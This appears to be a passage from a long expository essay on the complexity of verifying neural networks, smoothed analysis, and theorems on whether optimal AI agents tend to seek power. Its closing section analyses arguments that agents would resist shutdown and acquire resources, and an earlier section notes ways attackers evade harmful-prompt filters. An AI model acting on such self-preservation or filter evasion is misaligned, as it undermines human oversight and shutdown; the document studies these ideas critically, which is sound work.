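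Sälzer and Lange also completed the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but had not shown that some violating input has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU unit is on (passing its sum through) or off (outputting 0). Once these choices are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input in polynomial time if there is one. Verification is therefore easy for networks with only a few ReLU units, because every on-off pattern can be tried. Ten units have at most 1,024 patterns, but the 300 in each ACAS Xu network have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

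According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), networks with no ReLU or other nonlinear units are easy to verify at any size if their weights are known exactly, because each verification question is a single linear program. But if each weight may vary within a small range, for example because of hardware faults, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

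Even simple networks can be hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and a single output, as in the example above. It is also hard in another construction, where every weight and constant is one of three numbers: one negative, one positive and zero.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by restricting the network to a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer, with as many layers as needed. It encodes a whole assignment as one base-4 number, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 becomes 0.133, or 0.484375 in decimal. The difficult part is ensuring that the input is a valid code. A small subnetwork handles this by outputting 0 only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. The remaining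 layers read off the digits and check the clauses.

Networks with one unit per layer can be verified in polynomial time, but it is not known whether the same is true with two or three when inputs are arbitrary. Limiting a network's width doesn't make verification tractable in general. This hardness depends on inputs having ever more digits, because each variable takes up two binary digits. A 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a checker could try them all.

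Agarwal applied this kind of hardness to alignment. As Großmann reports the result, it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network (one that passes data through its layers once, without loops) has a non-trivial alignment property over its full input domain. This is unsurprising given the reduction above. If an output of 0 means harm, checking that the network is harmless on every input is as hard as showing that a formula can't be satisfied. The hardness comes from having to cover the full input domain, since checking one input takes only a single run. The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks resemble the hard ones, which encode formulas by design.

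### Transformers and very long texts

A transformer can read texts of different lengths, which makes it harder to verify in theory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers that accept or reject a text. It proves that, for one class of them, deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. If acceptance stands for some dangerous behaviour, this is the question of whether any prompt can trigger it. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is known to contain problems outside P, so this result, unlike NP-hardness, rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

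The proof relies on attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text takes in information from other positions. In the class they studied, known as unique-hard-attention transformers, each position copies from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. Even a small transformer of this kind can check an enormous record. Suppose a text lists the squares of a grid row by row, each with its column number in binary: 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on. At each square the transformer does two things:

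- It looks back at the previous square, and checks that the column number has gone up by one and that the two neighbours fit together.
- It looks back at the most recent square with the same column number, which is the neighbour in the previous row, and checks that these two fit together as well.

With N binary digits, the grid has 2ᴺ columns and can have any number of rows. Such a grid can record a complete run of a Turing machine with exponentially many memory cells, so finding a text that the transformer accepts can be as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

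Real language models differ from these transformers. They use softmax attention, in which a position takes a weighted average over many others instead of copying from one. They usually have richer information about word order, and they write text as well as classify it. The proof covers transformers with limited numerical precision, like real ones, but Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers with such precision can describe large sets of texts. They mention earlier work showing that verification is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, a class contained in EXPSPACE, for transformers that mix hard and soft attention at fixed precision. With softmax attention and unbounded precision, verification is undecidable.

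The most important difference is text length. A language model has a fixed context window, so any violating prompt must fit inside it, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the model on that prompt. So the question is in NP if the length of the window counts towards the size of the problem. The jump to EXPSPACE comes from allowing texts too long for any model to read. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't count as high, since these may be easier to verify.

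There has been little progress on methods that work for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on the problem, all about robustness. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates transformers into a simpler kind of machine that theorists know how to analyse. The translation needs a matrix whose size grows as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) raised to the power 2θ, where θ is a truncation parameter. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸. Its inventors have not yet tried it on a real transformer.

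### How verifiers cope in practice

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For ReLU networks, this already follows from the NP-hardness of verification if P differs from NP. Practical verifiers lack one of these properties, and most begin with a fast method that is sound but may be inconclusive.

The simplest such method computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. In the three-clause network above, with a and b between 0.9 and 1 and c between 0 and 0.1, the unit for clause 2 computes ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which is at least 0.7. The penalty for a is a − ReLU(2a − 1). Since a is at least 0.9 and ReLU(2a − 1) is at most 1, the penalty is at least −0.1, and the same goes for b. The other terms can't be negative. The total is therefore at least 0.5, which is below the true minimum of 1 but enough to prove that the output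 stays above 0 throughout the region.

If all three inputs range from 0 to 1, the method fails. It treats the two parts of each penalty separately, allowing x to be 0 in one and 1 in the other, so it can only show that each penalty is at least −1. The lower bound on the total is then −3, although the total can't fall below 0. Better methods, such as the linear bounds used by the leading tools, give tighter bounds because they track how values depend on one another.

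When the bound is too loose, a complete verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating a ReLU unit's on and off states as separate cases. For example, if a is at least 0.5, then ReLU(2a − 1) is on and the penalty is 1 − a, whose computed lower bound is no longer negative. The verifier computes new bounds for both halves, drops any half it can prove safe and splits the rest again. Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, splits only when it has to. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it keeps a provisional value for every unit and tries to repair inconsistent values before splitting. In the ACAS Xu experiments, many units never needed splitting. In the worst case, though, each additional unit doubles the number of cases.

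*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) claims that for some families of networks every complete verifier must take exponential time, which is more than NP-hardness can establish. The paper rightly warns that a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust, since the attack may have missed a bad input.

The field holds an annual competition. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The previous year's event had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The creators of the runner-up, vibecheck, built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude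 Code, an AI system that did most of the work. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples, tries two incomplete methods and then stops came ninth.

These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformer for image classification | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |
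| Image generator joined to an image classifier | up to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that the tools can verify it. The difficulty depends on how many inputs vary as well as on the network's size. If only five inputs vary, a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces, but this is infeasible with 150,000. Verification has improved greatly since 2017, when Katz and colleagues reported that earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. However, the competition's only text benchmark uses a classifier with 4,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

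The scoring rules reflect the fact that a violation is easier to check than its absence. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. They have no comparable test for a result that the condition always holds. A bug that makes a tool approve an unsafe network may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a tool's proofs are sound.

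Rounding is a further problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so two tools with contradictory answers could both be right. In 2026 they required the input to meet the limits exactly. A tool could still score with a counterexample whose output missed by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counted against tools that had claimed the condition held. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

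### What a robustness certificate shows about a language model

Many verification problems concern local robustness. The verifier tries to prove that no small change to a given input alters the network's classification. For images, a small change might mean making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Text has no such natural scale, so researchers often verify a small region around the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into.

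Such a certificate could help someone review a filter that blocks harmful prompts. Suppose a verifier proved that the filter blocks every version of a certain 20-word prompt in which each word is either the original or one of four listed alternatives. The proof would cover 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, prompts, far too many to test individually. An attacker who made only those substitutions could not get the prompt past the filter.

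But an attacker can also translate the prompt, split it over several messages or hide it in a long story. The certificate doesn't cover these attacks because they fall outside the region. If the region is defined by ranges of numbers instead of a list of words, it might miss close paraphrases and include points that don't correspond to any text. A verifier might then reject a filter because it fails at one of those points.

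Robustness is also different from correctness. If a filter wrongly lets through a request for help with a weapon, a robustness certificate might prove only that it lets through every slight rewording too. The reviewer still has to judge whether the original classification was right, and the certificate doesn't explain how the network arrived at it.

For a model that writes text, the reviewer also needs to know how much of the answer the certificate covers. Language models produce one token at a time and feed each back in as input. A proof about a single step might establish that the first word of a reply is always "Sorry", but the model could still go on to give the instructions it was supposed to refuse. To rule this out, the verifier would have to account for every possible continuation and, if the model can use tools, everything those tools might return.

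A safety reviewer would prefer a certificate that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model explain how to build a weapon. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the certificate would have to cover about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, and the verifier would still need a mathematical definition of "explains how to build a weapon".

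## Does the hardness survive small random changes?

The hard networks in the previous section have weights that encode a formula exactly. Perhaps a small random change to the weights would usually break the encoding and leave a network that is easy to verify. Something similar happens in linear programming, where smoothed analysis began.

### The simplex method and the squashed cube

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of some quantity under linear constraints. The constraints define a region with flat sides, and the best value, if there is one, is at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along the edges, always to a better corner, until it can't improve. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program. But in 1972 Victor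 Klee and George Minty published programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

Klee and Minty's example is a slightly squashed cube. In two dimensions, the problem is to maximise y, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The corners (x, y) are (0, 0), (1, 0.25), (1, 0.75) and (0, 1). A simplex method that visits them in this order improves y at every step, although an edge leads straight from the first corner to the last. Adding a third variable, z, between y/4 and 1 − y/4 doubles the number of corners, and the method can again visit all of them. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ corners. The method's pivot rule, which chooses among the edges that lead to better corners, determines whether it finds the shortcut. Theorists have found similarly bad examples for almost every major pivot rule.

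In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng express the smoothed complexity of an algorithm as

C(n, σ) = max over x of E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)]

Here x ranges over all inputs of size n, T is the running time, and g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers. The factor ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, so σ is the size of the noise relative to the input. E is the average over the noise alone. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if C(n, σ) is at most polynomial in n and 1/σ, so the bound may get worse as the noise shrinks.

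On a graph of running time against input, the smoothed complexity is the height of the highest peak after noise blurs the graph. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the graph has one spike, a billion steps high and a billionth of a unit wide. With noise of σ = 0.01, the input hardly ever lands on the spike, so the spike adds at most about 40 steps to the average running time at any point. Noise helps much less if the slow inputs lie side by side, as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs.

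Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. This version follows the outline of the region's shadow on a plane, so it takes no more steps than the shadow has corners. Their survey, *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explains that after the noise most of these corners are well away from flat. A walk around the shadow turns through 360 degrees in total, so if every corner turned by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners.

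Their original bound was far too large to predict real running times. For n constraints, d variables and noise level σ, it grew as n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰, so halving the noise multiplied it by about a billion. Halving the noise multiplies Bach and Huiberts's bound by only about 1.4, and they also show that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise than that.

### Hardness in the digits and hardness in the structure

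Small random changes do not make every hard problem easy. *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) cites a theorem that a binary optimisation problem, in which every decision is a yes or a no, has a smoothed-polynomial algorithm if and only if it has a pseudopolynomial one. A pseudopolynomial algorithm runs in time polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input, not in how many digits they have.

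One example is the knapsack problem, finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, but if the weights are whole numbers, a program can solve it by filling in a table with the best value for each possible total weight as it considers each item in turn. With 100 items and a limit of 10,000, the table has about a million entries. The problem is hard only if the numbers have many digits, and noise randomizes those digits.

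The travelling salesman problem, by contrast, stays NP-hard even if every distance is either 1 or 2. Unless P equals NP, it therefore has no pseudopolynomial algorithm, and noise in the distances does not make the shortest trip easy to find. The good smoothed bound for 2-opt doesn't contradict this, because 2-opt only finds a trip that small changes to the route can't shorten, and a very different trip may be shorter.

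In the formula networks, the difficulty comes from how clauses share variables, which depends on how the units are connected. Noise in the weights doesn't remove these connections, but it could blur the difference in output between safe and unsafe networks, and a proof of hardness has to rule this out.

### A noisy network that is still hard to verify

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives such a proof. An adversary chooses a ReLU network, and independent Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and constant, with rounding to keep the number of digits finite. The verifier must decide whether the noisy network's output stays at or below a threshold for all inputs between 0 and 1. It must always be right, but its running time is averaged over the noise.

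The proof starts from a stronger form of the hardness of 3-SAT, which Johan Håstad published in 2001. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have an assignment making every clause true from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false, even when every formula is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds. A tenth is close to the largest possible gap. A random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false with probability 1/8, so some assignment always makes at most an eighth of the clauses false.

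The network has one input per variable, and each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them correspond to the clause's three statements. Each computes ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the value of its statement, and has an output weight of 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(A − 1/3), where A is the average of the three values, and has an output weight of −1. These are the contributions to the output when every input is 0 or 1:

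| True statements in the clause | Three statement units | Fourth unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each true clause therefore adds 1/3 and each false clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't do better. Moving an input a distance δ away from the nearer of 0 and 1 costs δ/3 for every place where its variable occurs in the formula. It wins back at most δ/3 in each of those places where the clause was false, and nothing where the clause was already true. So the highest output of the network g is exactly

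max g = (m − u*)/3

where u* is the smallest number of false clauses that any assignment can achieve.

For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the highest output is 2,000 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1,800 if every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between, at 1,900, so the highest output is at least 100 away from it in both cases. For m clauses, this margin is m/60.

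The noise has σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1. Shifting one weight or constant changes the output by at most about twice the size of the shift, whatever the input. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and constants, and the total change averages at most about 0.009m. For 6,000 clauses that is 54, well below the margin of 100. Because the shifts are independent, the total is rarely far from its average. The correct answer therefore stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 6,000 clauses, the chance that the noise changes it is below 10⁻³²⁵.

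If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average for every network with this noise, a program could decide Håstad's problem by building the network, adding the noise itself and running the verifier. The program would give up if the verifier took more than 100 times its average running time, which happens at most 1% of the time. Imperfect random numbers add at most 1% to the chance of failure, and the noise adds less than 0.04% if the formula has at least 64 clauses. The program can lengthen a shorter formula by adding copies of it with new variables. An NP-hard problem would then have a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, so all of NP would lie inside BPP.

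Theorists generally assume this is false. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but the refutation of ETH does not affect it.

### Why the margin has to grow

The proof works at a fixed noise level because the margin and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m. The three-clause network in the previous section belongs to a family whose margin doesn't grow. The lowest output of a network in that family is 0 if the formula can be satisfied and at least 1 if it can't, however long the formula is. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin is always 0.5, and the combined shifts of thousands of weights could exceed that.

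Soltanalian compares the two situations numerically by joining up to 128 copies of a small network and finding the noise level at which a worst-case bound on the shifts still guarantees the answer in half the trials. When the margin grows, this level barely changes, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. When the margin stays constant, the level falls to 0.0000085.

A constant margin still gives a weaker hardness result. If σ is a small enough multiple of 1/m, the noise leaves the answer intact, and 1/σ is only a constant times m. A verifier whose average running time was polynomial in the size of the network and 1/σ could then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time on average. The growing margin also rules out a fast verifier at any single fixed noise level, no matter how its running time depends on σ.

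The result doesn't rely on the particular four-unit design either. The Max-Cut problem is to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A ReLU network can use two units to represent a link between members i and j as |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The ReLU network's highest output is then the largest number of links that can run between the groups. Max-Cut also has a version with a gap, so the same argument applies.

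Enough noise would destroy the encoding. In experiments with the small network at σ = 0.042, about 86 times the noise in the theorem, a single copy kept the right answer 69.5% of the time, and 128 copies together kept it 99.1% of the time. At σ = 0.063, adding copies no longer made the answer reliable. These experiments illustrate how an answer survives noise but not how hard it is to compute, because the copies share no inputs and are easy to verify one at a time.

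The paper is a preprint by a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and check the proof and draft the text. The theorem does not cover typical trained networks or verifiers that may return "don't know". Verification may be fast for networks with few inputs, networks in which few units switch on or off within the region, or networks with wide margins after training.

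### Weights known only within a tolerance

After random noise is added, the verifier still has only one network to check. An engineer may want a guarantee for every network within some tolerance, for example because an analogue chip reproduces each weight only approximately. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking such a guarantee is very hard even for networks without ReLU units.

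The difficulty comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. Suppose a network applies the same stored weight, w, twice to an input of 1, so that it outputs w². If w can be anything from 0.70 to 0.71, the output can be exactly 0.5, but only when w is the square root of 0.5, which is 0.70710678… and has infinitely many digits. Ordinary verification, where only the inputs vary, is in NP because if any violating input exists, there is one with few enough digits to write down. That argument fails when the weights can vary. The general proof combines many conditions of the forms a + b = c and a × b = 1, which are enough to encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

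Making the chip more precise does not remove this worst-case hardness, even if the tolerance shrinks as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights. However, the proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks (a common design for images) do. The complexity is still unknown if the network uses each weight only once, or if only one weight is uncertain.

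This matters for verifiers that translate a network into linear constraints with some whole-number variables. They can't handle uncertain weights simply by treating them as extra unknowns, because the constraints would then contain products of unknowns, which aren't linear.

### Learning and voting

*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that learning depth-three ReLU networks from examples of their inputs and outputs also remains hard after random noise has shifted their weights, even if the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution. Soltanalian points out that this result relies on an average-case conjecture instead of NP-hardness. The conjecture concerns certain simple generators of random-looking numbers, so a new attack on those generators could remove the support for this result without affecting Soltanalian's.

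Smoothing does help with learning from positive examples alone. An ecologist, for example, may have records of where people saw a species but no reliable records of where it was absent. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) starts from the older result that such data are not enough to learn a rule in the worst case, even if the rule is just a straight line separating positive points from negative ones.

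For example, suppose a million points lie on a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Half of all cases fall on one negative point, and the rest are spread evenly over the other points, which are positive. A learner who has seen 1,000 positive examples can't tell this situation from one in which every point is positive and equally common. It may therefore be wrong in half of all cases if it labels the unseen points positive, and in almost all cases if it labels them negative.

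Lee and colleagues give the learner unlabelled examples from a second, reference distribution, and assume that the true distribution isn't much more concentrated than the reference one. In the simplest version, no set of cases is more than 1/σ times as likely in the true distribution as in the reference distribution. With σ = 1/2, a point that makes up half of the true cases must make up at least a quarter of the reference cases. The learner would see that point repeatedly in the unlabelled data but never among the positives, and could conclude that it is negative.

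Under this assumption, every class of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, and it is three for straight lines in a plane. In the simplest version, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Smoothing removes an informational limit here, because the reference examples provide information that the positive ones lack. The computational problem is only partly solved, because Lee and colleagues' efficient algorithm needs further assumptions and its running time typically still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

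Impossibility theorems about voting can also weaken under noise. In an election with two candidates and an even number of voters, no rule can treat all voters alike, treat both candidates alike and always name a single winner. If the vote is tied, swapping the candidates' names on every ballot leaves the totals unchanged, so treating voters alike requires the rule to name the same winner, but treating candidates alike requires it to name the other one. This conflict arises only in an exact tie. If 10,000 voters each toss a fair coin, the chance of a tie is about 0.8%, and it shrinks as the electorate grows. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Lirong Xia (2020) analysed how fast a more general version of this impossibility disappears.

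Xia also studied Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The probability of the paradox either falls exponentially with the number of voters or does not vanish, depending on which opinions the adversary may give them. If a third of the voters rank the candidates ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, each majority leads by a third of the electorate, and slight noise in individual ballots won't reverse it. As in Soltanalian's network, the margin grows along with the total noise.

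### Where the noise is supposed to come from

Spielman and Teng justified their model by noting that most real problems come from noisy data. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) doubt that this explains why the simplex method is fast. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the table of constraints are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise replaces every zero with a small number. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, it slightly changes each 1/4 in the squashed cube's constraints, but a simplex method with a standard pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps.

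The entries in real problems may also depend on one another. PILOT4, a well-known test problem, has a constraint with arbitrary-looking coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. Changing them independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. Software manuals advise users to enter numbers as precisely as possible, whereas smoothed bounds improve as the noise increases.

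Bach and colleagues propose modelling the software as well as its inputs. Simplex programs tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, and some shift the constraints' limits slightly at random. Bach and colleagues prove that a simplex method with these features runs in polynomial time on average, under some assumptions about how users scale their inputs. The random changes come from the program itself, so they don't have to assume that the data are noisy.

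The same doubts apply to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, so independent noise may be a poor model of how they vary. Some developers also set many weights to exactly zero.

A smoothed bound also assumes that the noise is added after the adversary chooses the input, so it does not cover an attacker who controls the exact input. For the simplex method, such an attacker can look up how to build the squashed cube. Slowing down a sound verifier in this way only causes delay, because a verifier that runs out of time has not certified anything.

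The defender can sometimes add the noise instead. A company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust could shift the weights at random, then verify and use the noisy version. The supplier can't predict the shifts, so a smoothed bound would apply even to a malicious network. But for exact verification, Soltanalian's theorem rules out a polynomial smoothed bound at σ = 2⁻¹¹, unless NP lies inside BPP. Whichever exact verifier the company used, some networks would still be slow to check after the noise was added.

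## Do theorems about most goals apply to the goals an AI will have?

Some theorems about AI systems concern goals rather than networks or programs. They grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of π and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would both get further if they stayed switched on, kept their present goals, became more intelligent, and acquired technology and resources. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means. If he is right, people can predict some of an AI's behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, without knowing its goal.

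### Counting permutations

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this claim into a theorem about Markov decision processes. These are simple models of an agent acting in a world. At each step the world is in one of several states, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. The theorem relies on three definitions:

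- A reward function gives each state a number, and plays the part of the agent's goal.
- A policy is a rule for picking actions. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy is expected to collect more reward, where a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.
- The permuted versions of a reward function assign the same numbers to the states in every possible order.

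Suppose an agent can shut itself down, which leads permanently to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Staying on is optimal whenever B, C or D has the reward of 4, which is true in 18 of the 24 possible orders. The count is the same for any four distinct rewards.

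In the general proof, swapping A's reward with B's turns any reward function that makes shutdown optimal into one that makes staying on optimal. Different reward functions are still different after the swap, so staying on must be optimal for at least as many permutations as shutdown. Swapping A with C and A with D gives two more sets of permutations. None of the three sets overlap, so staying on is optimal for at least three times as many permutations as shutdown.

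Turner and colleagues prove the "at least as many" version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, whenever one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, but most of them are nothing like Pac-Man's score.

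"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by the reward it could expect if rewards were random. If each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in state A can expect 1/2, while one that can still choose the best of states B, C and D can expect 3/4.

The tendency to seek power depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the next state if it shuts down with the next state if it stays on, so staying on has no advantage. The option that gives more power may also take longer to reach some outcomes. Suppose one road leads straight to B or C, while another leads straight to D but takes a longer route to B and C. The second road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but an agent that dislikes delay even slightly takes it only if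 D is best, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues use an example with these figures to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents tend to seek power.

### Are safe goals rare peaks?

Shimi compared this theorem with smoothed analysis. He pictured the possible goals as a landscape where the goals that give no incentive to seek power are rare, steep peaks. Developers want to land on a peak, but a slight error would take them off it. For the simplex method, by contrast, the peaks are the slow inputs, which people want to avoid. Shimi drew two objections from the comparison. Developers may train toward the peaks, since nobody picks an AI's goal at random. And perhaps the only relevant permutations are small ones, which stay close to the intended goal.

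The objection about small permutations is strong. The noise in smoothed analysis is small, whereas a permutation can move the highest reward anywhere. Suppose a developer intends rewards of 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so that shutdown is optimal. An error of up to 0.4 in each number leaves shutdown optimal. If the developer instead confuses two adjacent outcomes in the ranking, only one of the three possible swaps, that of 4 and 3, changes the agent's decision.

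Suppose a goal is a ranking of 1,000 outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Staying on is optimal for 99.9% of the possible rankings. But if the intended goal ranks shutdown highest, 998 of the 999 possible swaps of adjacent outcomes leave shutdown optimal. The theorem gives the proportion of goals that favour shutdown, but it doesn't establish whether small changes to those goals would make staying on optimal.

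This doesn't make safe goals easy to specify. An agent that prefers shutdown to everything else is useless, so developers want one that works until someone asks it to stop. Developers may also make large mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting all permutations equally is a choice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect that one without bad incentives may still be hard to find. That may be true, but the count of permutations provides no evidence for it, because it is a claim about developers and their methods.

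### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond to the objection about training by counting only goals consistent with it, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of to the coin.

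Suppose the trained agent enters an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or go on to other states it never saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the data equally well, and the earlier argument applies again.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. A state that the agent reaches on its third step and never leaves is worth 8.1 times its reward, so shutdown beats it only if the reward for shutdown is more than 8.1 times as large. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, staying on is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. This is three quarters for n = 3, as in the small case, and 99% for n = 99.

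Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that fit its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent is patient. Finally, they assume that the agent can't reach any state seen in training from the new state.

CoinRun is evidence against the assumption that all rewards for unseen states are equally likely. If the agent's rewards for those states had been random, it would have behaved arbitrarily when the coin moved. Instead, it followed a simple but wrong pattern from training. Only experiments can show whether the patterns agents learn tend to favour staying on. The theorem also requires shutdown to be new to the agent, so it does not apply as stated if developers include shutdowns in training.

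Turner himself later argued, as Krakovna and Kramar note, that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward (2022). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal, since trained agents may be far from optimal. It requires only that an agent's decisions be retargetable, which means roughly that permuting the numbers that go into a decision can change what the agent chooses.

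For example, suppose an agent picks the best of A, B, C and D 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It shuts down with probability 77.5% if A has the highest reward, and stays on with probability 92.5% otherwise. So it is more likely to stay on than to shut down for 18 of the 24 permutations. The result covers many more kinds of agent than the original theorem, but it still counts the possible settings without showing which of them developers will choose.

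### What would random desires favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an AI's goals might be random and asks what the AI would then do. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are described by a number for each way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent, and each is as likely to be a given amount above a common average as the same amount below it. Sia always picks the option with the highest expected value.

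Gallow proves that, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with Turner's theorem. In the small case, A ranks above B in half of the 24 permutations, but staying on is better in 18 because it lets the agent choose among three outcomes, any of which might rank above A. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others start by waiting, so if there are many prizes she will almost certainly wait.

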